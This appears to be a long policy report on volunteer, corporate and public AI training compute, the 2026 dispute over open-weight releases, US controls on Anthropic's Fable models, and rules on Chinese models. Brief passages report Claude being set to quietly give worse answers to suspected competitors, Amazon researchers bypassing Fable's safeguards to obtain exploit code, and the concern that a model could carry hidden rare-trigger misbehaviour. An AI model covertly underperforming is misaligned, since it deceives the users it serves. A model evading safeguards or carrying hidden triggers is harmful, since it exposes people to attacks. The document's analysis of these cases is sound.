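The research behind a model is easier to share than the training. Volunteers shared the research for BLOOM, but the model was trained on a French public computer. The open project Marin works similarly. In August 2026 it started training a model with 535 billion weights, 23 billion of them active, while publishing the code, data recipe and results as it went. The chips were a gift from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model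 training run launched* (2026). Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) put the run at 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP on eleven racks of 72 chips. That is nearly six times the compute used for Covenant-72B, from fewer than 800 chips in one system. Outsiders can follow and discuss every decision, but the project could attempt a model of this size only because a donor paid for the chips.

### Could volunteers catch up?

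At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as Grok 4. But their compute had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At those rates, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

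Epoch AI doubts that this will happen on schedule, mainly because the organisers would have to attract so many chips. It offers two comparisons:

- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had more computing power at its peak than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. In 100 days that much power could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 40 times the Covenant run but only a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's.
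- The Bitcoin network uses equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data centre large enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

From these, Epoch AI concludes that internet training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, and that fast growth could last three to six years. Both comparisons are probably generous. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that Folding@home's computing power does not translate directly to AI, because the work is so different. Bitcoin miners bought their equipment because the network pays them, and a training network would need to earn similar sums from its models.

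The runs of 2026 also fell behind the trend. Covenant-72B used less than twice as much compute as Consilience, and Pluralis-8B used about a tenth as much. Unless somebody completed a much larger run unnoticed, growth this year was far below twentyfold.

Volunteers may have better prospects in reinforcement learning, where most of the work is generating attempts at problems. A machine can do this alone with a slightly outdated copy of the model and send back only text. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines to fine-tune an existing model with 32 billion weights. Kryś and colleagues note that the result seemed to perform worse than the original model, though training over the internet may not have been the cause. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in the ordinary centralised way.

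### When one company links its own sites

Large AI companies also train models across multiple data centres, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google did with Gemini 1.5. People often confuse this with volunteer computing. Kryś and colleagues suggest calling training "distributed" when one organisation coordinates it across many sites, and "decentralised" when a community supplies the chips without a central coordinator.

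The companies do this because few places can supply several gigawatts to one customer, but many power plants have a few hundred megawatts to spare. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyses a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of private optical cable. Each step would take about five seconds, and the sites could average their slopes in under a quarter of a second. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

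A rich company can therefore pay to avoid the slow connections that force volunteers to use DiLoCo. It can also use DiLoCo, which Google developed. Kryś and colleagues expect the hyperscalers to adopt any improvement that volunteers discover and to keep their lead.

A company that links sites in this way keeps full control, because it still owns or rents the chips, chooses the data and keeps the weights. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports research suggesting that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even if each combines all its sites.

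### Public computers

A public supercomputer is shared like a 1960s mainframe, but a government pays for it and academics usually use it for free. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre's machine, Alps, has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly equal to an H100 for training. The Swiss AI Initiative used Alps to train the first 70-billion-weight Apertus model on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, this took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about thirteen times as much as Covenant-72B. Public money has therefore produced a much larger open training run than volunteers have.

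| Public resource | Size | Who decides on access |
|---|---|---|
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 GH200 chips | The supercomputing centre, after experts review proposals |
| JUPITER, Germany, the largest machine in Europe's AI factories programme | About 24,000 GH200 chips | EuroHPC, the body through which European governments buy supercomputers, and German research organisations |
| National AI Research Resource, United States | A pilot that shares out time on many machines | The National Science Foundation and its partners, after reviewing proposals |

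OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 160 times the size of Alps and 70 times the size of JUPITER. Alps would need 3.7 years to complete a training run as large as Grok 4's, if it did nothing else and ran at 40% of its peak speed. The American programme has no single machine to compare with OpenAI's fleet, but its proposed budget was tiny next to one leading lab's spending on compute.

No single project gets a whole public machine for long, because climate scientists, physicists and biologists need time on it too. An academic team writes a proposal, waits for a decision, and receives a fixed number of hours, while a researcher at a leading lab can often try an idea the same day. Europe's AI factories also offer free computing time to start-ups and small firms, which widens access but increases competition for chips.

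Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that public computing moves gatekeeping from investors to the people who write the rules for sharing the machine. That seems right, although a committee with published criteria is easier to challenge than an investor who declines to fund a start-up.

### Pooling Europe's chips

Europe might do better if its separate computers could train one model together. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) examined this for the research organisation RAND in *Pooling Europe's compute*. They estimate that Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the start of 2026, compared with 1.4 million in the United States. By 2030, they expect 3.2 million in Europe and at least 19.4 million in the United States, counting confirmed and likely projects.

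RAND's American total is lower than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone, so the two studies must be counting different things. RAND's ratio of American to European compute is probably more reliable than either total. The United States had about eleven times as much as Europe, and by 2030 it would still have at least six times as much. Epoch AI counts about 300,000 H100-equivalents at a single site that Anthropic uses in Indiana, more than double RAND's figure for all of Europe.

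Andersson Lipcsey and Negele consider three obstacles to training a frontier model in Europe:

- Power. Linked sites help a lot here, because utilities are more willing to supply several small sites than one enormous one, and the sites can wait in different countries' queues for a grid connection at the same time.
- Politics. Linked sites help here too. Governments find it easier to agree when several countries get a data centre, and EuroHPC already gives them a way to share machines.
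- Chips. Linking sites adds none, but it could combine clusters that are individually too small for frontier training.

By a rough calculation, combining the clusters could provide enough computing power to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about four months, with 123,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed. But Europe would have to devote every AI chip it has to one model, including those owned by private companies. Frontier training has also continued to grow since xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025.

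The study recommends surveying spare grid capacity and the optical cables between countries, approving a set of sites in advance, and making permitting faster and more uniform. It also cites a lack of capital as a main cause of Europe's lag, and linking data centres would not fix that.

European governments that pooled their machines would have to share decisions about the model's data, design and release, whereas a company that connects its own sites can make those decisions alone. Pooling would spread control among more parties, but it could also be slow. Thirty governments might find it harder to agree on how to train the model than on where to put the data centres.

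### Do open weights and public compute need each other?

Lovén makes a stronger claim, that open weights and public compute each fail without the other. Without public compute, only those who own chips can properly examine a model whose weights are published. A public body that provides compute when weights are closed ends up handing out access to closed models, and so becomes a gatekeeper itself. Lovén argues for this claim but gives no measurements.

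The first half of the claim is too strong for audits, because auditors can rent GPUs. Running Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4 bits per weight would take about 24 H100s, which would cost around $8,000 a week at the Olmo team's price. Many universities could pay that for a short study, but they would struggle to pay for months of work or for fine-tuning all the weights. The claim does hold fully for training a new frontier model.

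Apertus is a partial counterexample to the second half. The Swiss team trained it from scratch on public chips, so they did not need anyone else's weights, and then published it. But Apertus is far from the frontier, and a public programme that wants to give researchers the strongest models has to get them elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic offered the American pilot some access to their models through APIs, which fits Lovén's worry.

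The case for combining public computers with published models is strongest when researchers want to build on an existing model. Repeating the later stages of Olmo 3's training, starting from the published base model, takes about 220,000 processor-hours, which Alps could supply in under a day. A public machine that is far too small to pretrain a frontier model can therefore support a lot of serious work on models that others have pretrained, as long as their developers keep publishing them.

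Lovén proposes rules that tie public computing to open models, such as a requirement that public computing programmes provide open-weight models. Governments could also require teams to publish the models they train with public chips, as the Swiss did with Apertus. Such a rule would have little downside for governments when the users are universities, but it might put off start-ups that hope to sell what they build.

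## The dispute over releasing powerful weights, and what governments have done

Rules that tie public computing to open models rest on the assumption that publishing weights is worth encouraging. Few people disagree with that for small models. The dispute is about models capable enough to help someone do serious damage, and it became more urgent in 2026 as open-weight models got much better at breaking into computers.

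### The case for release

Supporters of release worry most about who will control AI. A 2024 essay from Chatham House, a London policy institute, describes the concentration of power as one of the basic risks of AI and says governments should pursue decentralisation as a goal in itself, much as they enforce competition law. It warns that licensing AI developers, which large firms have often proposed on safety grounds, could leave AI development to those firms.

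In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, gives an example from mid-2026. Anthropic had adopted a policy under which Claude could quietly give worse answers to people who seemed to be training competing systems. It reversed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski objects that Anthropic assumed the decision was its to make. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and rejects openness at all costs. He wants a well-funded research commons with its own large computers, though he concedes its budget would not match those of the biggest labs.

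Supporters also argue that openness makes AI safer. Microsoft's industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) says that closed models can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a handful of them creates single points of failure. It adds that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

Research on open models, such as the work that traced and suppressed hostile behaviour in Qwen2.5, supports part of this. But the letter also relies on a comparison with open-source software, which is weaker when it comes to repairs. When someone finds a security hole in Linux, the developers fix it and nearly everyone wants the new version. If someone finds that a published model will help build a weapon, the developer can publish a safer version, but the people it worries about will keep the old one.

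### The case against

The letter concedes that a developer cannot control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the same problem. People who have the weights can also remove a model's safeguards, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimates takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

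In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that the risks of releasing some models likely to appear soon could outweigh the benefits. They thought developers could get many of the benefits in other ways, such as giving selected researchers deeper access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for compulsory government safety reviews of both open and closed models, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in 观察者网's Chinese article *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026).

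In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected openness to do more good than harm in the short and medium term, because it spreads useful technology sooner. He also thought openness would make it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI. But he worried that it would eventually make the race to build advanced AI closer. A lab that leads its rivals by six months, for example, can take a safety precaution that adds four months and still finish first. If openness cuts the lead to two months, the lab would lose its lead by taking the precaution.

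Bostrom drew on a mathematical model he had developed with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, in which competing teams decide how much safety to give up for speed. In this model, the danger can increase when teams know more about one another's progress. Sharing safety techniques has much less of this drawback, so Bostrom treated it separately from sharing ways to make AI more capable.

His paper predates today's language models, and he mostly considered research and source code rather than weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would race one another even if nobody published weights. But an open model a few months behind theirs adds to the pressure, because it threatens the revenue that pays for all their work, including careful work.

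### How much risk does a release add?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that both sides were often asking the wrong question. Open models can help criminals, but so can search engines. What matters is the marginal risk, meaning the extra risk compared with what people could already do using closed models or ordinary tools. They proposed assessing it in six steps:

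1. Describe the threat, including who would attack and how.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models.
3. Identify the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) compared earlier studies of misuse against a list of steps for assessing the risk that open models add. Most of the studies had skipped steps, and the paper judged the evidence too thin to settle most threats. One exception was fake sexual images of real people, a problem that open image generators had clearly made worse.

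The 2026 breaches of South Korean financial institutions show how hard the test is to apply. Over several days in late September and early October, someone broke into institutions including several of the country's largest banks. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, says that the attacker used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. To estimate the marginal risk, investigators would also need to know how far the attacker would have got with older tools, or with a closed model whose developer might have noticed the misuse. The speed and number of the breaches suggest that AI helped, but they don't show that open weights made the difference.

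Approving releases based on marginal risk also has a weakness, because each new model raises the baseline for the next. If ten releases in a row each increased the risk by 5%, none would look alarming, but together they would increase it by 63%.

### Delays, thresholds and vetted users

Several proposals fall between publishing everything and publishing nothing, including delaying the release of the full model. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019, starting with the smallest version, so that people could look for misuse before the full model came out.

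In 2026, the lag between closed and open models delays the open release of powerful capabilities, though nobody planned it that way. In April, Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model from general release because of its hacking abilities. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks on its own at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. The committee concludes that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity, although the lag in its example is five months.

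Whether five months is enough depends on what defenders do with them. Suppose they start using the closed model at once and take 30 days to find a flaw in a widely used program. Its maker takes another 90 days to fix the flaw, a common deadline in the security industry. That leaves 30 days before attackers have a similar model. If half of the remaining vulnerable machines install the fix every 30 days, then:

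exposed when the open model arrives = 1/2

exposed 60 days later = 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8

Five months should be plenty for a large cloud company, which can install a fix within days, but a hospital with old equipment may never install it. The delay helps much less against biological threats, since even the fastest Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year to develop, test and approve.

Another proposal is to release only models below some level of dangerous ability. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025, it trained a copy to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a hostile user could achieve. It released the model because the copy stayed below the level its own policy calls "high". This is a sensible test, but the company chose the threshold and ran the test itself, and a threshold applies only to developers who adopt it. Once one developer publishes a more dangerous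 model, others can argue that releasing theirs adds little risk.

A company can instead give its strongest model only to people it has vetted. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, released in June 2026, are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company offered Mythos only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Vetting gives defenders a head start without giving attackers the model. It also concentrates power in whoever decides who counts as a defender, and in June the US government took over part of that decision.

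### The US government takes two closed models offline

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. On the afternoon of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered it to deny all foreign nationals access to them, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was shutting off both models for everyone.

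Until the June order, American export controls had applied to the chips that train AI models but never to a model itself, according to Lawfare. The Biden administration had written controls for the weights of closed models in January 2025, as Just Security notes, but the Trump administration withdrew the rule before companies had to comply. The Harvard Law Review describes the June order as an "is informed" requirement, in which the department tells a particular company by letter that it needs a licence. The law is unclear on whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends a request to a model and gets an answer.

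The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried could produce the same exploit. Anthropic was in effect arguing that the marginal risk was close to zero, an argument supporters of open weights often use to defend a release. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a commercial interest in getting Fable back on sale.

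The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic had also promised to give the government earlier access to new models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports the terms in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Also in June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

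Opponents of open release think control should work this way, even if they dislike how the government used it. Someone found a fault, and the developer corrected it for every user. Nobody could have corrected every copy of Kimi K2.7. But foreign customers also learned from the order that they depended on the American government as well as on Anthropic. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence the day after the order and advertised access without borders.

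### Washington's response to Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). Most of the debate in Washington over banning the model therefore took place before anyone could download it.

CEPA, a Washington research organisation, says the case for a ban rests on claims that Chinese developers built their models on stolen American technology and that the models endanger national security. Both are objections to Chinese models and would not apply to an American open-weight model. But most of the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, so a ban would have removed much of the competition to American closed models.

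*The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that officials had considered several restrictions in 2025, but colleagues who favoured light regulation had blocked them all. Some of those colleagues had since left. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 a government panel approved a blacklist that included DeepSeek, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

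| Measure | Intended effect | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist | American companies need a licence to supply the listed developer | DeepSeek's listing on hold |
| Liability for hosts | Cloud companies must guarantee a Chinese model's security and pay for breaches | Considered and dropped in 2025 |
| Sanctions | Americans may not do business with the developer | Threatened in July, not imposed |
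| Procurement rules | Federal agencies may not buy or use the models | Before Congress |
| Disclosure | Companies must say on their websites which Chinese models they use | Under discussion |

The Entity List would probably do less than its supporters hope. It mainly restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they receive from it, such as downloaded weights. Zhipu is already on the list, and Americans can still download its models. Just Security calls using export controls on imports a "puzzling idea". Liability for hosts would have had more effect, because most users of very large models rent them from a cloud company, which would have had to decide whether hosting them was worth the risk.

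### Who signed the letter

The industry letter came out on 24 July, during this debate. About 25 companies and organisations signed at first, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August. The signatories ask policymakers to fund computing for start-ups and researchers, as well as shared datasets and testing tools. They also ask them to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and not to confuse ordinary distillation with theft. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes that the letter never mentions China.

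Most of the signatories stand to gain from open weights. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips that run the models. Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out machines, while Fireworks AI and Together AI earn much of their income by hosting open models. DoorDash saves money by using Chinese models. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that build on open models. The signatories also include non-profits such as EleutherAI and Mozilla, which supported openness long before K3.

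Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, though both sell mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported. Anthropic did not join. OpenAI's position is unclear. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* relays a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both urged restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. OpenAI told the newspaper that open and closed models both have a role, and that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework, not for opposing openness. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two labs, which were preparing to go public, would use a ban to protect their position from competitors. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" and thought it was mostly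 about money and market power.

That seems a fair description of the lobbying, and it is a reason to give little weight to the number of signatures. It doesn't settle who is right, since a chip company can be correct about single points of failure and Anthropic about cyberattacks.

### From no ban to rules on government use

The Decoder reported that the administration backed off after the outcry from Silicon Valley and turned to making American models more competitive. On 4 August, the administration showed AI companies a voluntary framework for testing new models before release, under an executive order signed in June. 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that open-weight models could face review later if their abilities jump. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*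 (2026), the text states that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. Officials also told the companies that Chinese open-weight models would not need testing.

As a result, the government examines models that their developers can still correct or withdraw, but not those that nobody can recall. This is somewhat odd, because testing before release matters most for models that can't be recalled. The practical reason is that a voluntary scheme works only on companies that want to stay on good terms with Washington, and Moonshot has little reason to care about that.

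Congress has since focused on the government's own use of AI. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would place similar limits on the Defense Department, and names ten developers, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba. In September, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) reported on a separate bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

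The defence bill also covers models "substantially derived" from the banned ones, whether by fine-tuning, compression, merging or distillation. Without this rule, a supplier could avoid the ban by renaming Qwen. But the rule may be very hard to apply. The Olmo team used answers from Alibaba's Qwen3 models in one stage of Olmo 3's fine-tuning, so the team might have to show that even Olmo 3, the best-documented American model, is not a substantial derivative. For most other models, officials would not have the records to check.

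In November the administration was considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, hoping to discourage it without a formal restriction. Airbnb, whose customer-service agent uses Qwen, told Reuters that it runs the few Chinese models it uses only through approved American providers. Officials had stopped short of punishing or restricting the developers, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, which carried the Reuters report.

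Two days later, the House committee published its report jointly with the House's select committee on China. The report compares Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is only partly convincing. Changing models is often much easier than replacing a radio mast, and Beijing cannot tamper remotely with weights that run on an American server. But a developer could train a model to behave badly in rare circumstances that ordinary tests would miss, and a buyer may not know which model is inside a product. The committee's proposals to find out which models are in use, and to build American alternatives, address these concerns better than a ban on models that people have already copied.

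At the start of December 2026, American companies could still legally use Chinese open-weight models, but those that sold to the government had good reason to avoid them.

### Europe's exemption for open-source models

The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some of its requirements. Developers of general-purpose models must normally write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. They don't have to do either if they publish the weights, along with information about the model's design and use, under a free and open-source licence. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

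The licence has to let people use, change and share the model freely. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model is disqualified if its licence sets limits based on the number of users or requires a separate commercial licence. The licences for Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open require large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement, so these models probably don't qualify. GLM-5.2 has an MIT licence and probably does qualify, as long as it counts as an ordinary model.

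Under the EU's AI Act, a model with "systemic risk" gets no exemption, whatever its licence. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can add models below that threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Training the largest Apertus model took a little over half the threshold amount of compute, so using twice as much text would have put a public, fully documented model under the same rules as GPT-5.

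The exemption also applies only to the model itself, so a company that sells a hiring tool built on an open model has to meet the Act's rules for high-risk systems, just as it would with a closed one. This seems reasonable, since making the weights public does not make job applicants any better off. The exemption mostly reduces paperwork for small developers, and does little to affect whether anyone may publish a very powerful model.

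### China promotes open release, for now

The Chinese government wants its developers to publish their models. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for open-source projects with international influence and encourages universities to give students credit for contributing to open-source AI. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment, but the requirement applies to the chatbot service, so it barely restricts developers who publish weights for use abroad.

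American critics regard this as a plan to make other countries dependent. The House committee quotes researchers at a state academy who describe combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". It also says that state funds and subsidised computing help developers survive heavy losses. A few researchers' description is weak evidence of what the government intends. Moonshot's hosting terms show that a developer can start with generous licences and tighten them once customers arrive, but Meta's terms are similar. DW reports that Beijing has called American threats of sanctions and bans "technological bullying".

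The policy could also change. An official Chinese safety framework from September 2025 already lists risks from open models, including flaws that spread to everything built on them and misuse by criminals who adapt them. The House committee says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. If it did, users abroad would have to get new models elsewhere, most likely from Meta or Amazon.

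### Remedies aimed at concentration itself

All these policies apply to finished models and don't address who owns the chips and data. Governments can address ownership more directly through competition law, by reviewing mergers, limiting what suppliers put in their contracts, or requiring dominant firms to do business with others.

Regulators have struggled to apply merger law because the leading labs' links to large companies are mostly investments and contracts. Britain's competition authority examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. It decided in 2024 and 2025 that it had no grounds to review any of them as a merger. It treated Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff at Inflection, a start-up, as a merger, but cleared it.

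Regulators may soon face a similar case. Zhou reports that Nvidia, which has already invested about $800 million in the American start-up Reflection AI, was discussing options that included hiring its core team. In October Reflection published its first open-weight model, Beam, with 501 billion weights. Regulators would have to weigh the loss of one of the few independent American developers of large open models against the chips Nvidia could give the team. They would also have reason to consider Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face.

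Xu and colleagues find that a merger between a model developer and a company that builds applications helps customers if experience with the model is very valuable, but can harm them if it isn't. In their mathematical model, the merged firm no longer charges itself a fee, so it invests more in adapting its model, but it also gives up the chance to switch to a better rival. This result supports case-by-case review over a general ban on such mergers. They also warn that subsidies for using AI models can backfire, because under some conditions the developer raises its fee by more than the subsidy.

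Cloud contracts matter more for the leading labs. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported that the partnerships behind OpenAI and Anthropic required the labs to spend much of their investors' money on those investors' clouds, and gave the investors access to sensitive information. Regulators could ban exclusive terms and stop a cloud provider's staff from sharing a customer's plans with the provider's own AI lab. The EU's Data Act already requires cloud companies to help customers switch providers, and bans switching fees from January 2027. Limiting long contracts would be riskier, because they lower the labs' costs and help finance new data centres.

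Interoperability, meaning that products from different companies work together, is already fairly good at the API level. Customers find it harder to move their experience with a particular model. Requiring providers to let them take their fine-tuning data, usage records and test results to a competitor would help. But Slater and Masiello point to web browsers as a warning. Firefox is open, works with the same websites as its rivals and pushed them to improve, yet most people still use a browser from one of a few big companies.

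The most direct remedy would be to make chip owners share their chips, as regulators have made telephone companies lease lines to competitors. The five hyperscalers owned about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Requiring them to offer 1% of that to outside developers on equal terms would provide about 140,000, enough to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in a little over three months. But the run would still cost about $700 million, so the requirement would help a rich newcomer that suppliers had turned away, but not a university without outside funding.
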